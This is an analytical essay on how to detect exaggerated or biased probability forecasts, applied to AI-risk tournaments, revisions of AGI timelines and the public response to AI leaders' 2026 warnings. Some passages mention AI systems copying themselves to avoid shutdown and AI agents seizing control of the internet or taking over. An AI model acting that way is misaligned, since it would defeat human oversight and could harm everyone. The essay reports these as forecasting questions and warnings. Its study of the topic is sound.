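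When Elliott and colleagues assumed that overprediction and underprediction were equally bad, they rejected the rationality of the IMF's and OECD's forecasts in 36 tests. When they estimated the relative weight of the two errors from the data, they rejected it in seven. They had only about 20 forecasts for each country, so the tests that did not reject rationality are weak evidence for it. But *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005), by the same three economists, shows that the usual tests can barely distinguish an irrational forecaster from one who considers one kind of error worse than the other.

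The idea carries over to probabilities. Suppose a forecaster wants a good Brier score but counts errors w times as heavily when the event happens. Someone who believes the probability is q will then state the p that minimises

w × q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

In the solution, the stated odds, p/(1 − p), equal w times the believed odds, q/(1 − q). If w is 4.75, a forecaster who believes 5% will say 20%, even without trying to persuade anyone.

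It rained after 5.5% of The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts, so w would be about 4.3. But a forecaster with that preference would inflate every probability, and it would rain after only about 19% of their 50% forecasts. The channel's mid-range same-day forecasts were accurate, so a constant dislike of missing rain can't explain the whole curve, and the software explanation fits it better.

### Answers in private and answers for pay

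All the tests so far need outcomes. For a catastrophe, a tester can instead look for signs that the speaker's stated probability differs from the one they believe.

The most direct way to detect inflated probabilities is to ask the same person twice, once for an audience and once in confidence. Cain's experiments with jars and houses did this by paying advisers for accurate private estimates. Testers don't need many people to spot a pattern. If each person's public figure were equally likely to be higher or lower than their private one, the chance that ten people would all give higher figures in public would be 1 in 1,024.

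Outside the laboratory, it is hard to get a sincere private answer. In a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, economists forecast under code numbers so that they can state what they believe without fear of embarrassment. Marinovic and colleagues considered comparing it with surveys that print forecasters' names. They report that, according to people in the industry, economists often send the anonymous survey the same figures they already prepared for publication. Anonymous forecasts also varied more than signed ones, although contest incentives should have made the signed forecasts vary more.

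Private surveys can leak, so a speaker with a cause has a stronger reason to give the same estimate in public and in private. Matching estimates are therefore weak evidence of honesty. A public estimate well above the private one is strong evidence of exaggeration, provided that the questions were identical and the speaker learned nothing new in between.

Researchers can also pay people to be accurate. Democrats and Republicans often disagree about facts such as the unemployment rate, and some may be giving the answer that flatters their party. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct answers, and for answering "don't know", reduced the gap. The average reductions in the paper's two experiments were about 55% and 60%, according to a passage quoted by Econlib (2013).

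If the parties' answers differ by 20 points without payment and by 8 points with it, payment has removed 60% of the gap, and that share probably did not reflect firmly held beliefs. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) reduced partisan differences over the state of the economy with payments, and also with on-screen appeals to be accurate. They attribute this to people giving agreeable answers even when they have, or could have worked out, less agreeable information. Some of the gap that payment removes may therefore reflect laziness rather than lying, since a person may work out the right answer only when paid to do so.

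Paying people for correct answers doesn't always close most of the partisan gap. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose one of five news articles on a topic and then judged statements about it. Some could earn money for correct answers. The researchers concluded that much of the disagreement was sincere.

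Small payments for correct answers may make survey respondents more accurate because they gain little by giving answers that favor their party. A campaigner whose reputation and funding depend on a 20% estimate won't change it for a dollar. The researcher also has to know the right answer to pay for it, so this method can't be used on estimates of the chance of a catastrophe in 2080.

### Scoring people against one another

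Two methods get round this by scoring people against each other's answers instead of the truth. In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it proves more common than people predicted. The main part of the score for an answer is

ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

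where the average is a geometric mean.

Suppose a tester asks a hundred specialists whether a risk is above 10%, and what share of the group will say yes. Thirty say yes, but the average prediction was 20%. Each "yes" scores ln(30/20) = 0.41, and each "no" scores ln(70/80) = −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who privately believes the risk is above 10% should expect that view to be more common than others predict, and so expect the honest answer to score best.

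Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the method in 2012 to ask more than 2,000 psychologists about their own research misconduct. They told some that truthful answers would earn more money for a charity of their choice. In that group 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The researchers didn't know who had really falsified data, but people rarely confess to something they haven't done, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth. Exaggerated fears are harder to judge, because neither a high nor a low estimate is obviously embarrassing.

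In *reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, two groups work on the same question without contact, and each person tries to predict the other group's median. The penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and that median. A forecaster who believes the probability is 5% and expects the other group to reason well does best by answering 5%. Answering 20% would add 0.0225 to the expected penalty, as it would under the Brier score. Karger and colleagues found that, on questions whose answers later became known, forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored on the outcomes.

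Both methods fail if all participants share a distortion. If both groups consist of campaigners who all expect the others to say 20%, then 20% scores best, even if they all privately believe 5%. The methods can't detect a shared motivated belief either, because they reward people for reporting what they believe without checking whether it is true.

### Checking whether the numbers fit together

A set of probabilities has to obey arithmetic. The chance of a pandemic caused by a laboratory accident can't exceed the chance of a pandemic from any cause. Someone who gives a 5% chance of disaster every year, if it hasn't happened already, must accept a 40% chance over ten years, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. And an overall estimate must match its parts:

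P(disaster) = P(disaster if governments act) × P(they act) + P(disaster if they don't) × P(they don't)

A tester could ask a speaker to estimate the parts of a risk in a long, dull questionnaire, then compare their total with the speaker's headline figure. If the speaker says 20% on television but the parts add up to 4%, at least one of the two figures is wrong.

People with nobody to persuade also fail these checks. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. One group estimated the chance of the break at 0.14% on average. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break at 0.47%, even though both events together can't be more likely than the break alone. Adding details to a scenario can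 make it seem more plausible.

Breaking a question into steps can also bias the answer. Multiplying six cautious guesses of 50% gives 1.6%, and the steps may leave out other routes to the same disaster. A gap between the headline figure and what the parts imply is therefore a reason to ask the speaker for an explanation. It is more suspicious if the speaker's headline figures are consistently higher than the parts imply, and only on the subject they campaign about.

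### How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass

A forecaster can do well on a calibration test without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In a place where it rains on one day in five, someone who says "20%" every day will be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that even a forecaster who doesn't know the average can become almost perfectly calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

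A forecaster can do this by using only round numbers and keeping a tally for each of how many more or fewer rainy days have followed it than the forecasts implied. A number whose tally is zero is safe to use. If no tally is zero, the forecaster looks for two neighbouring numbers, the lower of which has had too much rain and the higher too little. Such a pair must exist, because it can't rain too rarely after forecasts of 0% or too often after forecasts of 100%.

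Suppose the 20% forecasts have had two rainy days too many and the 30% forecasts one too few. The forecaster then chooses at random, saying 20% with probability one-third and 30% with probability two-thirds. Rain would increase the error in the 20% forecasts and reduce it in the 30% forecasts, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these probabilities, the two effects nearly cancel on average whether or not it rains, so the errors never build up much. They cancel more closely if the forecaster uses steps smaller than ten points.

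Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem extends beyond calibration. An ignorant forecaster who randomises cleverly can pass any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and that a real expert would be almost sure to pass. In 2008 Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests that continue indefinitely, if the verdict at each date depends only on the forecasts and outcomes so far. Marinovic and colleagues mention some ways to avoid the problem, such as assuming that nature follows only certain patterns or making the forecaster use simple rules.

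Comparing forecasters' accuracy is a more practical defence. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts were miscalibrated, but they were still more useful than stating the average frequency of rain every day, which is calibrated but uses no knowledge of that day's weather. The Weather Channel's Brier score was 0.095, while the constant forecast would have scored 0.148 (lower is better).

These theorems concern ignorant forecasters who pass, so a forecaster who fails can't use them as an excuse. An exaggerator can pass by a simpler method, giving the same probability to inflated warnings and to events that are practically certain, much like the forecaster who said "50%" on both stormy and calm days. Testers can make this harder by choosing the questions themselves and by judging warnings separately from other forecasts.

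### From a bias to a motive

When a test finds that probabilities run too high, the cause may be strategic exaggeration, but it may also be software, bad luck on related questions, a greater fear of one kind of error than the other, overconfidence or a motivated belief. Marinovic and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that the heavy weight forecasters gave to private information could come from overconfidence, and that their own estimate may be too high if forecasters started from different beliefs.

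Chen and Jiang tried to distinguish strategic bias from overconfidence by checking whether the bias followed the incentives. Analysts slanted their forecasts more towards good news when their employers would later earn fees from the company they covered. They weighted information more accurately early in their careers, when mistakes would do more damage to their reputations, and when the company was about to publish its results. Analysts who were unaware of the bias would not be expected to adjust it in this way.

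They also found that less able analysts exaggerated more than better ones with similar track records, and inferred that analysts knew their own ability and the weaker ones were gambling. That inference is less secure, because if two analysts with similar records don't know which of them is better, both will trust their private information equally, and the weaker one will trust it too much without exaggerating on purpose. The link to fees is better evidence of deliberate exaggeration, though a hopeful employee may sincerely think well of a client.

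A researcher could test warnings for strategic exaggeration by checking whether an organisation's estimates rise before funding decisions and fall when it expects an audit. The test would need many estimates, and the researcher would have to rule out new evidence arriving at the same times.

Forecasters sometimes explain the bias themselves. Bruce Rose, the Weather Channel meteorologist who had told Bickel and Kim how the software worked, later told Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that the company would probably have been in trouble if its rain forecasts had had no bias. Silver explains that viewers blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Bickel and Kim's calibration curve is compatible with both the software and this motive, and the motive came to light only through an interview.

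## The track record of people who forecast AI risk

A long enough track record can show that a forecaster's probabilities run too high, and people who forecast the dangers of AI are starting to build one. Since 2022, researchers have asked superforecasters, AI scientists and people worried about AI how fast it will improve and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Many of the answers about speed can now be checked. The researchers collected probabilities, sometimes paying for accuracy, and compared them with one another and with events. They did not experimentally vary exaggeration or test how listeners responded to it.

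### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some of its 172 questions would resolve within two years and others not until 2100.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's summary of its reasoning. The institute paid bonuses for accuracy. Because forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in time to pay bonuses, it also rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts (a form of reciprocal scoring) and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

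The institute published these median forecasts in 2023, in a report that it summarised in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the experts' estimate was about eight times higher. Few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

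Individual experts could not easily have raised the 3% median by exaggerating. A campaigner who believed 10% and said 30% would not have changed the median, because both figures are above it. To raise it, people who believed less than 3% would have had to claim more than 3%. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war, which someone campaigning only about AI would have no reason to do. A general view of how fragile civilisation is seems a more likely cause of the high figures.

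The choice of experts probably mattered more. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading threat. Just over half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world were unusually open to the idea. If so, their median estimate would be higher than that of experts in general, even if everyone was sincere.

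### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four were about AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI can do. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
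| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The Olympiad result favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the outcomes were independent. Rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four, so the combined ratio is probably closer to the typical ratio for a single outcome, about 3 to 1.

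The superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

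Across all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters still failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly, and such rules do well on those. Superforecasters tended to assume that little would change, and they therefore scored well on most subjects but badly on AI.

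The institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. A small link could still exist, because even if all 169 people had answered every question, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 would have been hard to tell from chance. These scores therefore don't show that better forecasters side with either the worried or the sceptics.

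The next set of questions resolves in 2030 and will be a larger test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why forecasters disagree about AI risk. It recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts who were concerned about the risk. The participants read, forecast and argued for eight weeks, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

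Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

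Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The institute then looked for *cruxes*, events by 2030 that would change people's estimates. It asked each participant how likely an event was, and what they would believe about the catastrophe if it did or did not happen. For example, someone at 25% might give an event a 20% chance, and expect to drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. (The two must average out to 25%, or the person's numbers contradict each other.)

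One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said such a finding would worry them, and the concerned group said its absence would reassure them. Yet participants expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to only about 21.5. Faster progress on AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were not strong cruxes.

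The groups agreed more about the distant future. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. They also disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out once humans arrived.

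The sceptics were concerned despite their low estimate. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone who heard only "20%" and "0.12%" might think that only one side wanted action.

Both groups probably meant their numbers, since they defended them in private for weeks and the institute removed names from the quotations it published. This is weaker evidence of sincerity for the concerned group. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project and also funds work on AI safety, recommended many of its members, who may have felt that a funder was watching.

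### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers who do not work on safety have less reason to exaggerate, since alarm could bring restrictions on their own field, though they may also like to hear that their work is momentous. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 results and was published in a journal in October 2025. It covers answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

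Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

One version of the question asked for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The paper describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, whose median answer before the event was about 50%. That audience had chosen to attend, and the question and date were slightly different.

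The gap between the 5% median and the 16.2% mean matters to anyone who suspects exaggeration. Suppose 75 of 100 researchers say 5% and the other 25 say 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.25%. If those 25 privately believed only 20%, the mean of what all 100 believed would be 8.75%, but the median would still be 5%. A minority of exaggerators can therefore nearly double the mean without changing the median, so listeners worried about exaggeration should ask for the median.

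The researchers' forecasts of progress also depended on how Grace and colleagues asked. Respondents expected a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task in 17 years when given the probability and asked for a date, but in 34 years when given dates and asked for probabilities. The combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The equivalent forecast for the automation of every *job* was 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

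In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) uses this as an example of how slow the forecasts had been.

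### Whose forecasts of AI progress were closest

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18.

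Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too slow. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027. His forecast of AI company revenue may turn out too high. He and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or GDP.

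Many of these forecasts came from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Most of the panel's forecasts were far milder than company leaders' warnings.

Todd's comparison covers a single period in which progress sped up, so anyone who expected fast progress would have scored well. Still, it counts against the simplest charge of hype, which is that company leaders inflated their forecasts of AI's abilities in order to attract investors. Listeners who suspected this and cut the forecasts heavily would have ended up further from the truth than listeners who believed them.

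### Forecasters who changed their minds

Surveys catch people once. For a few forecasters there is a record of many years, and it shows how they responded to evidence that hurt their case. The best documented are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. Both work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the year by which each of them gave AGI a 50% chance:

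| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| 2020 | 2050, then 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

(Some of the early dates are Lifland's reconstructions from answers to slightly different questions.)

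In 2021 Lifland assumed that people interested in AI safety were biased towards early dates, so he preferred later ones. A year later he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks. He had discounted other people's forecasts for suspected bias and ended up less accurate.

Both men moved their dates later during 2025, when they were famous for warning that AGI might come soon. Some slippage is normal, because someone who always thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within five years will move the date a year later every year. But Kokotajlo moved his date about three and a half years later in the twelve months to January 2026, so he was responding to evidence, and a campaigner who only wanted to frighten people would have kept quiet about the change.

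The press treated the change as a retreat. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that newspapers had compared the scenario's year, which was the authors' most likely year, with a new median. The two can differ. If a forecaster gives 10% to the years before 2027, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, then 2027 is the most likely single year, but the chance that AGI has arrived passes 50% only in late 2029.

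The authors were partly responsible for the confusion, since a vivid story set in 2027 will lead many readers to think the authors expect it to happen then. But when the story was published, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, put Kokotajlo's median at 2028 and other team members' medians later, and suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

Lifland and Kokotajlo later graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that the things they could measure were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this average hid a large miss, since the speed-up AI gave to programmers and researchers was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A reply noted that AI companies' revenue had since risen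 from 80% of the prediction to above it.

The forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The big change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down, they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it before 2029. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top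 experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Their main reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They reported this and asked what was wrong with the model.

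The same post calls for an industry-wide pause, so its authors have a motive to forecast early dates. Their record makes it less likely that this motive produced the number. They had moved their dates later when the evidence was weak, and this time they relied on another organisation's measurement. They could still have overreacted to one report.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also collected other people's revised forecasts. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, now thought an AI takeover was possible within six to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

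Mowshowitz complained that many of the updates looked like "people fixing their failure to update previously". Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because any foreseeable change should already be in the estimate. When many people move the same way at once, on evidence that had been accumulating for months, they have probably been too slow to update, which is a fault in a forecaster but the opposite of alarmism.

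### What a good record on AI progress can show

People who expected rapid progress in AI have earned some credibility for competence. They have also shown some honesty, in the narrow sense that they published forecasts that events could contradict and revised them in both directions. But this record does not test whether their estimates of the probability of catastrophe are accurate.

Nearly everyone in the 22-person study expected AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. The median probability was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. Dividing each group's risk estimate by that figure gives a rough chance of catastrophe *if* such AI arrives, which is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. The groups disagree almost entirely about this conditional risk. If sceptics became certain that powerful AI was coming,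 their overall estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

The speed of AI progress could still affect risk estimates indirectly. Sceptics expected centuries between powerful AI and the end of human control, which would leave a long time to prepare. If they now think the gap is a few years, they have lost one of their reasons for expecting things to go well. The superforecasters' worst misses in the tournament also came from assuming slow change, and much of their optimism about extinction rests on the same assumption. An honest sceptic should probably raise their risk estimate somewhat, but the scores don't show by how much.

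Other forecasters also have good records. A commenter on the tournament's results noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the prediction site Metaculus had done well in a 2023 contest and gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted to having picked only a handful of cases and to already leaning toward higher estimates.

### Estimates that are too high without anyone lying

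A sincere and competent community could still produce inflated estimates if its members looked at many possible dangers and concentrated on the ones that seemed worst. This is the optimizer's curse, which titotal simulated in 2026 for a researcher ranking threats to humanity.

In the simulation, a researcher considers 100 threats. Each threat's true chance of causing extinction is at least 1 in 10 million, and threats ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. The researcher's estimate for each threat is off by a random factor, which is less than 100 in either direction about two-thirds of the time. The researcher reports the threat with the highest estimate. Over thousands of runs, the median reported estimate was about 60,000 times too high. A typical top threat had an estimated risk of 1% and a true risk of about 1 in a million.

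The overestimate grows with the number of threats, from roughly a thousandfold with ten to about a millionfold with a thousand. Making the typical error ten times smaller shrinks the overestimate by a factor of about 100. titotal also mixed 50 well-understood threats with 50 speculative ones whose estimates had larger errors. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. For comparison, the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* puts the risk from AI over the next century at 10% and the risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, a ratio of 100.

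The weakest part of the model, as titotal says, is the assumed spread of real risks. With these settings, only one threat in 100,000 has a real chance of 1% or more. The chance that any of the hundred threats has a risk that high is about 0.1%, so under the model a researcher who reports a 1% risk is almost certainly wrong before anyone looks at the arguments. Someone who thinks that building machines more capable than people is unlike a random draw from a list of hazards will not accept this assumption, and there is no record of past extinctions that could settle the matter.

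Another objection is that most people in the surveys did not choose AI from a list. AI researchers answered questions about AI because that is their field, and the tournament's organisers picked the topics. The curse would then apply to whoever first decided that AI deserved a survey. Pooling many estimates also cancels random errors, but not shared ones. titotal doubts that discussion removes shared errors, because people with high estimates tend to gather, recruit others and drive out the unconvinced.

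Wording may also inflate estimates, as it did in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of the public. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because experts had mostly settled their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller one could greatly change the experts' figures.

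The philosopher David Thorstad has argued in a series of blog posts, *Exaggerating the Risks*, that published estimates of several risks are much higher than the evidence supports. This too is a criticism of poor reasoning and doesn't imply that anyone was dishonest.

### When a higher risk weakens the case for reducing it

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) also questions whether high estimates help the people who give them. The paper starts from Ord's estimate of a one in six risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 and the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% chance that civilisation will collapse by then. People usually assume that such numbers strengthen the case for reducing the risk.

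Suppose every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same extinction risk, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. This equals the value of only four centuries if the risk is 20% a century, because humanity will probably not last long, and 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f, while later centuries stay as dangerous as before. Humanity's chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival secures this century and the expected future after it, which are together worth v/r, where v is the value of one century. The gain is therefore f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Cutting a 20% risk to 18% is worth a tenth of a century, and so is cutting a 2% risk to 1.8%.

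If the future grows more valuable, high risk estimates do more to reduce the value of cutting risk. Suppose the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from now. Cutting this century's risk by 10% is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and almost 50,000 times if it is 0.2%.

The main reply is that humanity may be passing through a *time of perils*, after which new institutions or technology make extinction very unlikely. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show the value, in centuries of human life, of a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming that the risk later falls to 0.01% a century.

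| How long the dangerous period lasts | Risk of 2% a century | Risk of 20% a century |
|---|---|---|
| One century | 20 | 200 |
| Twenty centuries | 14 | 3 |
| Forever | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the danger ends with this century, cutting the risk by a given fraction is ten times as valuable when the risk is ten times as high. If the danger lasts for two thousand years, a higher risk makes the same cut less valuable, because humanity would probably die out later anyway. Thorstad thinks the "time of perils" idea, that the danger is high now but will soon fall, is probably wrong. Many people who worry about AI would disagree, since they expect the next few decades to determine whether AI ends up safe.

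The result also depends on caring mostly about the distant future. For people who only want themselves and their families to survive this century, cutting the risk by a tenth removes two percentage points of danger if the risk is 20%, but 0.2 points if it is 2%. Inflating the risk therefore makes action look more worthwhile to most ordinary audiences. It has the same effect on someone who cares mainly about the far future only if they also believe the danger will soon pass.

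## How the public judged AI leaders' warnings in 2026

Few people have seen an AI forecaster's track record. In September 2026 the heads of AI companies, who had a great deal of money at stake, warned of catastrophe, and the public had to decide how seriously to take them. Pollsters asked Americans how worried they were, whether they trusted the leaders and whether they thought the warnings were sincere. The pollsters did not test how people judge exaggeration, since they neither varied the size of the stated risk nor asked whether the leaders privately believed a lower figure.

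The warnings came within about a week of each other. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports his warning that, without more time for safeguards, large numbers of AI agents could be able to seize control of the internet within six to 12 months. That weekend, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

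Amodei's warning has a date, September 2027, but it will still be hard to score because it concerns what AI agents might be able to do if companies don't take more time over safety. If agents haven't taken over the internet by then, Amodei can say that they were able to but didn't try, or that the safeguards worked.

### The charge that the warnings were a sales pitch

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three motives that critics have attributed to AI companies. Some critics think the warnings are hype, because an AI that could kill everyone must be clever enough to do office work. Others think talk of extinction distracts the press from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular theory is regulatory capture, in which companies get governments to write rules that suit them. If AI is too dangerous for most companies to build, a few large,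 well-connected ones might have the market to themselves. Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks all three are clearly false.

Critics can call AI leaders' warnings advertising without accusing anyone of lying. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings. AI is very expensive and its business model is still speculative, so the investment will pay off only if people use AI in every part of their lives. To persuade them, companies must make AI seem powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. The warnings therefore help to sell AI, "intentional or not".

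Serazio also recalls the March 2023 open letter in which Elon Musk and others called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed.

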